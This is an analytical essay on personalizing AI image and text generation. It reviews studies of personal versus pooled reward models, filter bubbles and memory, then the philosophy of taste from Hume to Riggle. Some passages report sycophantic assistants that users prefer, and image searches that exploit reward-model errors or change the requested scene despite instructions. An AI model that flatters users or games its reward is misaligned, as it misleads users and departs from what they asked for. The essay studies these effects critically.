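Predicting ratings is useful only if it leads to pictures that people like better. Maerten and colleagues left the image generator unchanged and searched for better prompts. In each round, a language model wrote 20 variations of a prompt, FLUX.2-dev generated a picture from each, and a reward model scored the pictures. The prompt whose picture scored highest was used to start the next round, and the search ran for up to five rounds.

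With HPSv3 or Q-Align, another pooled reward model, the pictures drifted toward a generic, oversaturated style that the team calls the "AI look". Q-Align also made them less realistic and less faithful to the prompt. PAMELA mostly changed lighting, camera angle and viewpoint, and the changes differed from user to user. For example, one user's pictures became darker, while another's shifted to a downward view.

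The team attributes the saturated look to the taste of a particular group. When they steered PAMELA toward the average preferences of different age groups, the pictures for younger people were more saturated. They conclude that pooled models reflect the preferences of whichever raters dominated their data. This is possible, but the pictures show what PAMELA predicts young people like, and the team didn't ask young people whether they liked them. A simpler explanation is that optimizing images for the highest score exploits errors in the reward model. If raters slightly prefer more colour within the normal range, a reward model may keep rewarding colour far beyond it.

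PAMELA can push images toward realism even when the prompt asks for another style. One prompt asked for mossy rocks floating in a sea of clouds, "inspired by surrealist art", and PAMELA made the scene look more like a photograph over successive rounds. Maerten and colleagues take this as a sign that people prefer realism, but a user who had asked for surrealist art might object, just as Ban and colleagues did when their tuned model replaced requested styles with photorealism. A personal reward model still learns most of its standard from everybody's ratings, and six in ten of PAMELA's own images were photorealistic.

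The search could also change what a picture showed, although the instructions forbade this. For a prompt about houseplants against raw concrete, both of one user's runs ended with a mystical forest and both of another's with a city street, so neither user got the scene the prompt described. The runs were independent, so the model was evidently responding to something stable in each user's vector.

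### Pictures for the viewer and pictures for someone else

To find out whether viewers agreed with the model, Maerten and colleagues showed six of the original raters pairs of pictures made from 18 prompts, without telling them how the pictures were made. The raters made 7,650 comparisons, which the team converted to Elo scores, the kind used to rank chess players. The difference between two Elo scores gives the chance of winning, which is shown in the last column and calculated with the usual formula.

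| Pictures | Score | Expected wins against the untouched picture |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the viewer with PAMELA | 1065 | 57% |
| Tuned to another participant with PAMELA | 1038 | 53% |
| Untouched | 1016 | 50% |
| Tuned with HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| Tuned with Q-Align | 922 | 37% |

The most useful comparison is with pictures tuned to someone else, which went through the same search with the same reward model and differed only in whose taste they were tuned to. They still beat the untouched pictures by 22 points, so nearly half of the 49-point gain for pictures tuned to the viewer comes from things that other people like too. The remaining 27 points reflect the viewer's personal taste, and mean that a viewer would choose a picture tuned to them over one tuned to someone else about 54 times in 100.

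That is a small effect, and it may not be reliable. Maerten and colleagues report that both kinds of PAMELA pictures scored significantly higher than the untouched ones, but they don't report whether the difference between 1065 and 1038 is significant. Thousands of comparisons by six people are also weak evidence of how six other people would respond, and the test used only 18 prompts. All six people had been in the training data, and the model predicts such people best. For someone who had rated only 15 pictures, the personal part would presumably be smaller.

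The large gap between pictures tuned to the viewer and those tuned with HPSv3 or Q-Align shouldn't count as evidence for personalization either. Most of it arises because tuning with these two models made the pictures worse, while tuning with PAMELA improved them even when they were tuned to another participant. Pooled scores can also improve pictures, as when Ban and colleagues combined popular votes with checks on the content and produced images that voters liked better. A fair comparison would have included pictures tuned with PAMELA's predictions for the average viewer, which might have scored about as well as the pictures tuned to another participant, or better.

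### What each person wants from an answer

What someone wants from a written answer can depend on their circumstances as well as their taste, a difficulty that is less obvious with pictures. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can predict such wants. It uses 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and each with a list of points that user wanted covered. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, wrote one answer that covered the points and one that avoided them. Human annotators gave both kinds of answer high marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but the answers that avoided the points scored only about 1.5 out of 5 on the user's list.

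Without any information about the user, the best model picked the right answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. When given the user's list, the same model was right 98% to 99% of the time. So judging answers is easy once a model has been told what a person wants, and the hard part is finding that out.

The 76% doesn't show that models can guess most personal wishes, because many items on the lists were things nearly anyone would want. One user with a problem at work, for example, wanted advice on talking to a supervisor. The answers that avoided the user's points also scored somewhat lower on general helpfulness, at 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 compared with about 4.9. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had written both answers and may have recognized which one it had written to be useful.

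Ma and colleagues then tried giving reward models the user's earlier questions. Adding this history to the prompt made most of them less accurate, since they had never learned to use it. Training a separate model to predict the list of points from the history worked better. The reward model then used the predicted list as its criteria. This recovered the lost accuracy and often improved on it, but accuracy stayed far below the 98% reached with the real list.

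VPL scored between 58% and 67% in this test, and PAL scored only about 50%. These scores don't fairly measure either method, because both learn from several choices by the same person and each person here had asked only one question. The team therefore had to replace the part of PAL that stores a user's weights with a network that estimates them from the history.

### From choosing answers to writing them

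A reward model that predicts choices well may still be a poor guide for writing. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to select the best of 16 answers by a small language model, and then to train that model. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy led to the second-best answers both times. The benchmark's ranking correlated with answer quality at only 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for training, although older benchmarks did worse.

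Rezk and colleagues found the same weakness in personal reward models specifically. Training a separate language model for every user would cost too much, so they used the reward model to steer a shared one as it wrote. At each step, the program considers the most likely next tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

ln π(token) + λ × reward,

where π is the language model's probability and λ sets how strongly the user's taste counts. The accuracy of the reward model alone barely predicted how well this combination ranked answers. One likely reason is that a reward model usually learns from complete answers but must here judge unfinished ones.

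They also had the system propose titles for researchers' papers from the abstracts, then compared these with the titles the researchers had written. Methods whose accuracy differed by 20 percentage points produced titles of almost the same quality. The best approach for language models with at least 3 billion parameters was to put a selection of the user's past choices in the prompt, without a reward model. This agrees with Ryan and colleagues' finding that their largest judge gained from examples but not from a written persona. A title in a researcher's own style is a limited test of taste, though, because people don't always want to read what they would have written.

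If this holds for larger models, personalization may not require methods as complex as most of these. An assistant could directly use a record of which drafts a user accepted, though the record would still contain only a few of the user's choices for each new kind of request.

### Midjourney's profiles

Midjourney already personalizes pictures for the public and has had far more practice at it than any of the research teams. Users build a profile by repeatedly choosing between two pictures or by liking pictures they come across. The company at first required about 200 judgements, many more than the 15 ratings in the PAMELA test but fewer than the 365 that a typical PAMELA rater supplied.

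Midjourney's announcements don't describe how the system turns choices into a profile, and they give no accuracy figures. The company could easily run the comparison that Maerten and colleagues used, by showing users pictures made with their own profile, with a stranger's profile and with none, and asking which they prefer. Without the stranger's profile, the test could mislead. Users might prefer personalized pictures only because every profile pushes the model toward what most Midjourney users enjoy.

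The requirement of 200 judgements suggests that the company also found small samples inadequate. But people who will rank that many pictures are probably more interested in images than most, and a method that works for them may not suit someone who wants a single birthday card. Counting likes toward the total reduces the effort, but a like carries less information than a choice between two pictures made from the same prompt, because it doesn't show what the user passed over and people can only like what the site has shown them.

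## Evidence on whether personalization narrows the person

A system that predicts a user's taste well could create a filter bubble. Spotify's podcast experiment did not settle whether this happens, partly because so many listeners played only one or two podcasts. Newer experiments test AI agents, programs that choose or act on a user's behalf. Any narrowing should be easier to see in these experiments because the user can't overrule the agent's choice.

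### Letting an agent choose

Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, used the records of 1,000 American Facebook users from 2007 to 2012. For each user, they drew 100 pages the user followed, such as those of singers, brands or television shows, and arranged them in 50 pairs. GPT-4o picked one page from each pair for the user to follow next, and was not told that the user already followed both. A generic agent received only the pair. A personalized agent also received the user's age and gender, ten other pages the user followed, and a 20-line description that GPT-4o had written from the user's status updates. For a human baseline, the team picked one page from each pair at random.

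They counted a selection as distinctive if few people in the dataset followed its pages, and measured topical diversity as the entropy of the selection across Facebook's page categories. To measure psychological diversity, they used personality tests that the users had taken. They averaged the scores of each page's followers on five traits, such as extraversion, and calculated how much these averages varied across a person's selection. Psychological diversity is high when some of the pages attract extraverts and others attract introverts. The table gives each agent's difference from the random selection, in standard deviations.

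| Measure | Generic agent | Personalized agent |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Topical diversity | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| Psychological diversity | +0.12 | −0.09 |

The personalized agent kept people more distinct from one another than the generic agent did, but it narrowed each person's range of topics more. All the effects are small. If the scores follow a bell curve, the largest effect would mean that 62% of the personalized agent's selections were less varied in topic than the average random selection, compared with 50% if the agent had no effect. The generic agent reduced some kinds of diversity but not others.

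A random pick is also a poor substitute for a person's choice. Suppose half of a user's pages are about music and half about television. If an agent picks the music page whenever a pair includes one, 75% of its picks will be about music, which reduces the effective number of topics from 2 to 1.75. But a user who liked music slightly more would get the same result by choosing alone. Consistent choices tend to look narrower than random ones, so the study can't show that an agent is narrower than the person it replaces. The comparison between the two agents is fairer, since both presumably had consistent preferences.

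Because users already followed every page on offer, an agent could favour some of their interests over others but couldn't introduce a new one. The team also dropped 16% of the pairs because an agent, usually the generic one, failed to name a single page.

Matz and colleagues have since added an experiment with a newer model and real human choices. 348 people each chose 10 to 15 titles from catalogues of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts, and GPT-5-mini then chose the same number for each person. One personalized agent used a 20-line summary of the person's ChatGPT history. Another used the titles the person had just chosen in the same medium and had to add new ones. Some agents chose the whole list at once, and others chose one title at a time. The third measure now uses embeddings of the titles' descriptions instead of personality scores, so it measures how much the contents differ.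 All figures in the table are again differences from a random selection, in standard deviations.

| Who chose | Distinctiveness | Topical diversity | Diversity of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participants themselves | −0.63 | −0.36 | −0.46 |
| Generic agent, whole list | −2.05 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Generic agent, one at a time | −2.20 | −1.05 | −0.59 |
| Agent with chat summary, whole list | −0.15 | −0.37 | −0.62 |
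| Agent with earlier choices, whole list | −0.76 | −0.39 | −0.72 |
| Agent with earlier choices, one at a time | −0.31 | −1.72 | −1.39 |

People's own choices were narrower than a random selection on every measure, as the objection to the Facebook study would predict. The agent with a chat summary covered topics as evenly as people did, and its lists were only a little narrower in content. It also picked less popular titles than people did. The generic agent strongly favored popular titles but covered more topics than people did.

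Lists narrowed much more when an agent worked from a person's earlier choices and picked one title at a time, adding each pick to the record. These lists were about 1.4 standard deviations narrower in topic than people's own. Personalization explains only part of this, because the generic agent also became much narrower when it picked one title at a time. Someone who plans a week of dinners at once will usually vary them, but someone who asks each evening for the single best dish will keep getting something close to the favourite. An assistant that suggests one film every Friday also picks one at a time, so this result may be the most relevant to everyday use. However, the agent had to choose among titles the person had passed over, and the team didn't ask people to make a second list of their own for comparison.

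Matz and colleagues conclude that choosing items one at a time also worsens the loss of distinctiveness, but in their figures it lessened the loss for the agent that worked from earlier choices. Popularity is a loose measure of distinctiveness. An agent that recommended the same obscure documentary to all 348 people would raise every list's distinctiveness score.

Most of the personalized agents also failed to reproduce differences in how much variety people like. People who chose unusually varied lists for themselves were generally no more likely to get varied lists from their agents, except when the agent worked from their choices in the same medium. The variety in a person's Spotify listening is fairly stable over time, so a system that learns only which things a person likes misses a lasting part of their taste.

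The experiment also tested a milder form of personalization. Participants chose from a catalogue shown in random order, in an order meant for a general audience, or in an order GPT-5.2 had fitted to them. The order did not significantly affect the diversity of their choices. All 150 titles remained available and each person made only one list per medium, so this is weak evidence about a service that hides most of its catalogue for years. But it suggests that people who make the final choice keep their usual range, at least at first.

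### When an assistant remembers

Many assistants now have a memory, which stores preferences from past conversations and adds them to later requests. In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the variety of answers. They extracted 1,000 preferences from real conversations with chatbots. For each preference, a language model wrote an open-ended request in the same category but for a different situation. A preference for jazz while studying, for example, might lead to a request for music for a long drive. The researchers collected ten answers to each request from each of six models, and had another model group the answers that offered a user essentially the same thing.

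With a memory system, the entropy of the answers was 34.1% lower on average than without memory. All ten answers were equivalent in about 34% of cases, compared with 6% without memory. Newer models still show this effect. GPT-6-Sol, which gave the most varied answers without memory, lost the most variety. Its entropy without memory corresponds to an effective number of about 2.8 different answers, and mem0, the most restrictive memory system, reduced that to 1.6.

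Giving the models the entire conversation history instead of a memory hardly changed the variety of their answers, so information about the user doesn't narrow the answers by itself. In the full history, the preference was one remark among many unrelated conversations. A memory system probably makes it far more prominent by picking it out and placing it beside the new request.

Tan and colleagues kept only requests that had drawn varied answers without memory and for which the user's known preference was a natural answer, so the loss of variety on ordinary requests is likely to be smaller. They also sampled ten answers to each request, while a user would normally see one. They measured variety for one user at a time, so they did not test whether memory makes different users' answers less alike, as personalization did in the experiments on choice.

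### Tastes that take time to learn

These tests treat a person's taste as fixed and measure how much of it a system serves. But people also learn to like things. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022) describes a well-known pattern in psychology, in which liking for something new rises over the first exposures, peaks, and then falls as boredom sets in. It also cites a review of more than a century of research on this pattern in music. If taste develops this way, a system that serves only a person's present taste can keep new tastes from forming, while its predictions still look accurate.

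In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Knight uses hip-hop to argue that personalization can keep listeners from developing new tastes. The genre began at parties in the Bronx in the 1970s, radio stations avoided it for years, and it took two decades to become the top-selling music in America. Knight imagines a recommender in 1978 that plays early hip-hop for listeners used to disco and funk. They don't respond within the test period, so the system stops playing it, and they never hear enough of it to start liking it.

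The length of the test can change which style wins. Suppose a listener's enjoyment of funk is 6 every week. A new style scores 2 in its first week and one point more each week until it reaches 9. Over four weeks, funk totals 24 and the new style 14, so the system drops the new style. Over ten weeks, the new style would have won by 62 to 60, and its lead would have kept growing until the listener tired of it.

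Knight's mathematical model includes both the rise in enjoyment and the eventual boredom, and a curator in the model can go wrong in two ways. It may account for how taste develops but plan over too short a period, as in the example. Or it may treat engagement as a fixed sign of quality, although its own past recommendations helped produce that engagement. In the second case, the system plays a good song until people tire of it and attributes the falling interest to the song itself. A rest would restore their enjoyment, but the system never learns this because its own behavior keeps making its forecasts come true.

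In the model, moderate prediction errors can make listeners better off in the long run, because mistakes expose them to unfamiliar styles and give their favourites a rest. Too much error hurts because the recommendations are no longer informative. Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, reports that Knight checked the results in 1,000 simulated trials with no human participants. The simulations show what follows from the model's assumptions that appreciation grows slowly with exposure, that the platform judges success over a much shorter period, and that it controls what people hear.

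The last assumption is the weakest. On Spotify, most people chose more varied music for themselves than the service selected for them, and friends, films and parties also introduce people to new styles. The history of hip-hop only partly supports Knight's argument. The gatekeepers who ignored the genre were human, and people at the early parties evidently enjoyed it at once. A personalized recommender might have found more listeners like them, while a chart of already popular music would have left it out. Knight's example of overexposure, the fading appeal of superhero films, also involves products that studios sold to a mass audience. His argument counts against any curator that judges new work too quickly, whether or not it personalizes its choices.

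A listener whose personalized system stops recommending a style has no chance within that system to come to like it, and may never know what is missing. When a whole population hears the same music, by contrast, some people will come to like it and recommend it to others. The twin studies make this narrowing more plausible because they traced much of private taste to individual experience, though they didn't follow anyone's taste as it changed. Cross, writing in the *Journal of Aesthetics and Art Criticism*, argues that heavy reliance on recommenders built to hold people's attention reduces exploration and reshapes their taste in ways that tie them to streaming platforms. Testing this would take years of exposure, far longer than any of the experiments described here.

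### What the political experiments found

The best-known experiments on filter bubbles concern news and politics, where Pariser warned that people would mostly see views they already hold. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) suggests that the danger could be greater with language models, because they interpret and summarize information as well as selecting it.

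Large experiments have mostly found smaller effects than this warning implies. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a copy of YouTube's interface. An earlier version, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), describes the method. People watched up to five real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Some received recommendations that mostly agreed with the last video, and others received an even mix of both sides. The one-sided recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but hardly changed their opinions. The sessions averaged only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania.

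A longer experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election replaced the personalized feed with a chronological one. This changed what people saw but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, point out that turning an algorithm off may not undo its earlier effects. They assigned 4,965 X users to either the chronological or the algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative in their views on policy and current events. Moving in the other direction had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led some users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off.

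Neither change affected how hostile people felt toward the other party. On X, the average user moved in one direction instead of deeper into their existing beliefs, so the shift isn't a filter bubble in Pariser's sense. It looks more like the kind of shared lean that worries critics of pooled standards, although it came through a personalized feed.

These results may not carry over to art, mainly because the experiments measured opinions. Political scientists care about what people watch chiefly because it affects what they believe or do. In art, the range of what people watch or hear is itself a large part of what is at stake, and one-sided recommendations on the copy of YouTube did change what people watched. Party loyalty, family and news from outside the feed also help steady political opinions. A person with no opinion of Javanese gamelan music has no similar influences, and no opposing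 side will argue for it. On the other hand, people tire of hearing the same kind of song, which pushes them to look elsewhere, and it isn't obvious that they tire of agreement in the same way.

### Assistants that agree with their users

Whether companies build systems that broaden people's taste will depend partly on what users want. For *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people in the United Kingdom talk with GPT-5 for three to five minutes about a topic such as space exploration or taxing the rich. The researchers randomly set the assistant to argue for or against a proposal on that topic, and to sound extroverted or introverted.

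People rated an assistant that shared their opinion as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive, and were more satisfied with it. The effects were moderate. For example, people's support for a proposal correlated at 0.29 with their trust in an assistant that argued for it. Similarity didn't always help, though. Matching the assistant's personality to the user's had no benefit, and introverts liked the introverted assistant less than extroverts did.

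People found assistants that agreed with them more persuasive, but their opinions moved further toward assistants that disagreed with them. Eder and colleagues suggest that AI may be unusually persuasive when it disagrees. Part of the movement may be a statistical effect, because people who give a strong answer on one questionnaire tend to give a milder one the next time, and this counts as movement toward an assistant on the other side. Still, it is possible that people get more from an assistant they like less.

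Each participant talked with only one assistant, so the ratings suggest which one people would choose but don't test it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a direct test, in which 500 people talked with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant and then picked one to continue with. The flattering assistant was chosen by 54.6% of them. Those who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

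The other 45% wanted something else. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) also found that users didn't want more flattery than current models provide, and that they preferred the newer GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o for reasons other than flattery. All three experiments dealt with opinions or advice, where disagreement can feel like criticism. An unfamiliar song is less personal, and the Spotify users who listened most widely were the least likely to leave. People may therefore accept more challenge to their taste than to their views.

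## Arguments for a shared taste and for individual taste

Experiments can show that people's choices have narrowed or that their stories have grown more alike, but not whether that is bad. The answer depends partly on what taste is for. If some works are better than others, people who come to agree about them may be judging better. But if taste is part of what makes someone a particular person, the same agreement could be a loss.

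### Practised judges and hurried voters

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume started from two beliefs that seem to conflict. One is that a feeling can't be mistaken, because it doesn't describe anything outside itself, so a thousand people may feel differently about a poem and all be right. The other is that it's nonsense to rank the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton. Hume resolved this by asking whose feelings should count.

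1. Human minds are enough alike that certain qualities in a work naturally please anyone whose faculties are in good order.
2. Most people's faculties fall short, because they lack delicacy (the ability to notice small details), practice, experience of comparing works, freedom from prejudice, or good sense.
3. A few critics lack none of these.
4. Therefore the joint verdict of such critics is the standard of taste.

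As evidence that minds are alike, Hume notes that Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because luck and habit can also keep a work popular. Songs in the experiment with eight separate music markets became hits partly by luck, and schools may still teach Homer because earlier schools did. Still, pleasing readers in many countries over two thousand years is a harder test than pleasing listeners on one website for a few weeks.

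Hume explains delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a barrel of wine and call it good, except that one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather thong. The men had noticed something real, and they would have been right even if nobody had emptied the barrel.

It's unclear how to recognize a good critic without already knowing which works are good. Hume answers that whether someone is a good critic is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence. We can check how much practice a critic has had without judging the works, but delicacy is harder to check independently. Hume's best test of it is how a person responds to works that many nations and ages have approved, which assumes part of the standard he wants to establish.

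A pooled reward model also turns many judgements into one standard, but the judgements come from a very different group. Arena's votes come from the site's users, who aren't selected for their practice in judging. They compare only the two outputs in front of them, while Hume wanted judges who had compared works admired in different ages and nations. He also thought that a first look involves a "flutter or hurry of thought", and that florid, superficial beauty pleases at first but soon loses its appeal. The oversaturated pictures developers get when they optimize for pooled scores seem much like that kind of beauty.

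Voting comes closer to meeting Hume's condition that a judge be free from prejudice, because Arena's voters don't know which model made an output. But Hume's freedom from prejudice also requires a judge to take up the point of view that a work assumes, as a modern reader of an ancient speech has to imagine its audience. A voter who rejects an image in the style of Elsa Beskow because they have no interest in picture books hasn't done this, yet their vote counts as much as any other.

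Using many raters doesn't correct these faults. Suppose each of 10,000 raters overrates saturated pictures by half a point and also makes random errors of about two points. Averaging shrinks the random error to about 0.02 points but leaves the half-point bias unchanged. Developers could instead hire practised judges and give them time to look twice. The judges might still not agree, since even professional designers often disagree about which of two interfaces is better.

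Hume wouldn't have found that surprising. He called preferences that come from a person's temperament, age or country "innocent and unavoidable". He thought a reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and that a critic who approves of only one style of writing is making a mistake. So even a reward model fitted to ideal critics would justify at most a common standard of how well each kind of work is done, not giving everyone the same kind.

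### Kant's claim on everyone

Kant, in *Critique of the Aesthetic Power of Judgment* (1790), asked what a person claims in calling something beautiful.

1. Someone who finds a wine pleasant speaks only for themselves, but someone who calls a flower beautiful claims everyone's agreement.
2. No rule or description can prove that the flower is beautiful, so the claim has to rest on the speaker's own feeling.
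3. One person's feeling can support a claim on everyone only if it doesn't depend on private interests, such as a wish to own the flower, and if other people share the capacity for it.
4. Therefore anyone who calls something beautiful presupposes a shared capacity, which Kant calls a common sense.

In Kant's account, a person who calls something beautiful makes the judgment "just as if it were objective", without waiting to find out whether others agree. The judgment is a claim about how people should respond, so a poll can't establish it. If 90% of voters prefer a picture, a reward model can predict that the next voter will probably prefer it too, but this doesn't show that the next voter should.

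Many votes may not express judgements of beauty. Kant considered a judgement of beauty partial if the least interest entered into it, and a user who picks a photograph of a glass house because they would like to live there is expressing a wish about houses. Kant asked for more agreement than Hume did, but his argument gives less support to a standard built from votes than to a practice in which people who disagree look again and nobody can settle the dispute by citing a majority.

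### Sunstein's common experiences

Shared experience can be useful even if nobody judges well. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this case in *Republic.com* (2001), a book about people who filter their own news and entertainment. He argues that citizens of a large, varied country have to solve problems with strangers, and that they find this easier when they have seen or heard some of the same things. Because such experiences become rarer when everyone filters for themselves, he concludes that people can each get what they want and still lose something valuable together. No single user has much reason to prevent this, because most of the benefit of a common experience goes to other people.

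Sunstein's argument requires people to experience the same work, so it is a poor defence of pooled reward models. Even a bad film would be enough if half the country watched it. But people who each receive a slightly different story in the same style lose variety without gaining a common story to discuss. A broadcaster or publisher who gives many people one work serves Sunstein's purpose much better.

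The argument does not rule out personalization either. People need only some works in common, and someone who reads a story generated for them can still watch the same match as everyone else. The objection becomes serious only if generated works displace most published ones. Recommender systems, at least, have sometimes made people's choices overlap more.

### Mill and the coat that fits

John Stuart Mill gave two arguments for individuality in *On Liberty* (1859), and they have different consequences for personalization. The first is that people differ in what they enjoy and in what helps them develop, so a single pattern of life will suit some and stunt others. Mill compares this to buying a coat, which fits only if a tailor makes it to measure or the buyer has a whole warehouse to choose from.

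A per-user reward model saves the user effort, but it depends on an accurate estimate of their taste, and ten or fifteen ratings are not many to base one on. A generator with varied output needs no such estimate because the user chooses from what it produces, and sometimes they choose something that no per-user model would have suggested. If matching the user's taste were all that mattered, developers could choose whichever approach was cheaper.

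Mill's other argument is that people develop judgement and discernment only by using them, and someone who follows custom makes no choice and so gets no practice. He was objecting to people who copy their neighbours, but a person who accepts whatever a program predicts they will like gets no more practice, even if the result suits them perfectly. On this argument, it is better to give people a wide range to choose from than to fit the output to each person.

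### Why a world of agreement would be worse

Nehamas (2001), in *A Promise of Happiness*, objects to Kant's demand by describing what it would mean to satisfy it.

1. If judgements of beauty were binding on everyone, each person would have to regard anyone who disagreed as somehow defective.
2. Tastes differ everywhere, so this mutual contempt could end only in a world where everyone liked the same things for the same reasons.
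3. A taste that hangs together is part of a person's character, and character is partly what sets one person apart from others.
4. In a world of complete agreement, nobody would have a taste of their own.
5. Therefore complete agreement isn't worth wanting, and a judgement of beauty is not a demand for it.

Nehamas calls a world where everyone loves the same things "desolate, desperate", and he thinks it would be no better if everyone loved Shakespeare than if everyone watched *Baywatch*. This directly contradicts Hume, for whom it would matter a great deal whether people agreed on Shakespeare or on *Baywatch*.

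Nehamas's argument works against complete agreement, which no generative model is likely to produce. People could all admire Bach but differ about nearly everything else, and each would still have a recognizable taste. Someone can also think a friend is wrong about one novel without finding the friend defective. So Nehamas gives a reason to care about distinctiveness, but he doesn't show how much of it people need.

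He also thinks having taste requires more than differing from other people. In his view, bad taste is usually a lack of connection between a person's choices. He finds Norman Rockwell's paintings trite but respects the critic Dave Hickey's admiration for them because it fits Hickey's democratic values. A generator that assigned each user a style at random would make people's pictures differ without giving anyone taste in this sense.

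A per-user reward model seems to do better, since it could keep one person's pictures consistent and unlike other people's. But Nehamas also says that people who let a critic or a celebrity decide what they like have that person's taste instead of their own, and a per-user model has to base much of its standard on other people's ratings. He adds that consistency can make every new choice predictable, whereas a good character can still surprise. A system that scores outputs by their resemblance to old favourites would tend to produce predictable choices.

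Nehamas compares finding a work beautiful to making a friend, because in both cases people hope to get something they can't yet imagine wanting. A model that predicts people's taste from their past choices is badly suited to providing that, though a developer could deliberately include outputs that the model ranks lower.

### Working out a judgement for oneself

Nguyen argues in *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement* (2020) that the value of taste lies in forming opinions about art for oneself, more than in having good ones. A sufficiently accurate model could supply good opinions, but a person who simply adopted them would skip the activity that makes taste valuable.

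1. People who appreciate art try to get their judgements right. They look again, give reasons and argue over details.
2. Yet they think it wrong simply to adopt an expert's verdict, although the expert is more likely to be right.
3. This makes sense if the main value lies in the activity of working out a judgement, while the aim of being correct gives the activity its shape, as the aim of winning does in a game.
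4. Therefore a shortcut to the verdict removes most of the value, just as a marathon runner gains nothing by taking a taxi to the finish.

Nguyen's main example is Brandon, who goes round museums with an audio tour. He looks at every painting and accepts the tour's judgement only once he can see what it describes. But he never chooses what to look at or forms his own interpretation, and his whole aesthetic life is like this. Nguyen contrasts him with Kate, who thinks carefully about every film she watches but sometimes judges films she hasn't seen based on the director's earlier work. Her claims about unseen films are unfounded, but her aesthetic life is still going better than Brandon's.

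A model that predicts someone's taste can therefore help them judge or replace their judgment, depending on how the prediction is used. Nguyen does not object to recommendations, because a person who uses one to decide where to look still has to do all the judging. By the same reasoning, a system that picks twenty pictures out of a thousand and lets the user compare them does no harm. A system that shows only its top choice leaves the user less to judge, and an agent that buys the picture or queues the film without asking leaves almost nothing.

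Predicting that a user will like a picture is also different from judging that the picture is good. Nguyen (2023), in *Art as a Shelter from Science*, extends the rule against deferring to experts to inference from past evidence, which is how a per-user reward model works. "You will like this" may be a good reason to look at a picture, but a user who concludes from it that the picture is good has made Kate's mistake. Martínez Marín, in *Varieties of Aesthetic Autonomy*, holds that autonomy applies at several stages of appreciation, so a person may accept help at one stage and refuse it at another.

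Unlike a recommender, a generator can also make works that need less of this activity. Nguyen observes that people are disappointed when they understand a work too quickly, and that the most admired works are the ones nobody finishes interpreting. Raters tend to favour text that is easy to process. A per-user model that learns from quick ratings may therefore give someone stories they like on first reading but few that reward rereading.

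A related problem is that a developer who measures success by how often people like what they are offered may record a decline when their aesthetic lives improve. Nguyen's account of his own eating habits is an example. He once enjoyed fast food without thinking about it. After a trip with a friend who introduced him to more complex food, the burgers in his small town lost their appeal, and he had to travel a long way for a satisfying meal. He made fewer favourable judgements than before, but he thinks his aesthetic life had improved in important ways.

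His account covers appreciation, but much of what people ask generators for serves other purposes. A person who wants a birthday card, or quiet music to work to, loses little by skipping the struggle. One might also doubt that appreciation is much like a game, since people can enjoy looking closely without aiming for a correct verdict. The objection to shortcuts would still hold, because someone who skips the looking misses that enjoyment.

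### Company without agreement

Nehamas doesn't treat taste as purely private. In *An Essay on Beauty and Judgment*, he explains that a person who finds a novel beautiful guesses that life would be better with more of it, and imagines a community of readers, though never the whole world. Riggle's *Can't Kill the Vibe* also develops a position between demanding agreement and retreating to private preference. His example is the television critics Gene Siskel and Roger Ebert, who argued about David Lynch's film *Blue Velvet* and disagreed as much at the end as at the start. If conversation about art has to aim at agreement, they failed, but it seems odd to call such a lively exchange a failure.

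1. People form an aesthetic community when they help one another develop what they value and how they value it.
2. Many conversations about art are good because they create such a community.
3. People can do this without supposing that they ought to end up agreeing.
4. Therefore conversations about art can be good without that supposition.

In *The Hope of Agreement*, Hansen and Adams (2023) accept much of this but think that Riggle leaves out why people bother to give reasons. Following the philosopher Stanley Cavell, they hold that speakers hope for agreement even when they have no right to expect it. They illustrate the alternative with a comic radio broadcast from 1997, in which a fictional critic promoted a book that would supposedly settle all arguments by sorting bands into those that rock, rule or rot. Listeners phoned in to argue. In Cavell's version of the wine story, the taster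 is vindicated by getting other people to taste the iron, not by the discovery of the key. A reward model's score has the same fault as the book, because reading a number can't make anyone hear what is good in a song.

Riggle replies that agreement alone can't be what people hope for. Two friends might talk themselves into agreeing that Andy Warhol's *Brillo Boxes* are wickedly scary, but that would not be a success. He concludes that people must hope to agree on a proper standard, which makes this view hardly different from the one he rejected. His argument seems too quick, because a person can hope to find common ground without assuming that it exists.

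The arguments for pooled and personal models depend on much the same conditions. People have to differ enough to have something to tell each other, which counts against a model that teaches everyone one style. They also need works in common. Siskel and Ebert could not have argued about *Blue Velvet* if each had watched a version made for him. Users of personal generators could still share works by showing one another what they had made, but only if others were willing to look at pictures fitted to someone else.

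### Fewer options and lost traditions

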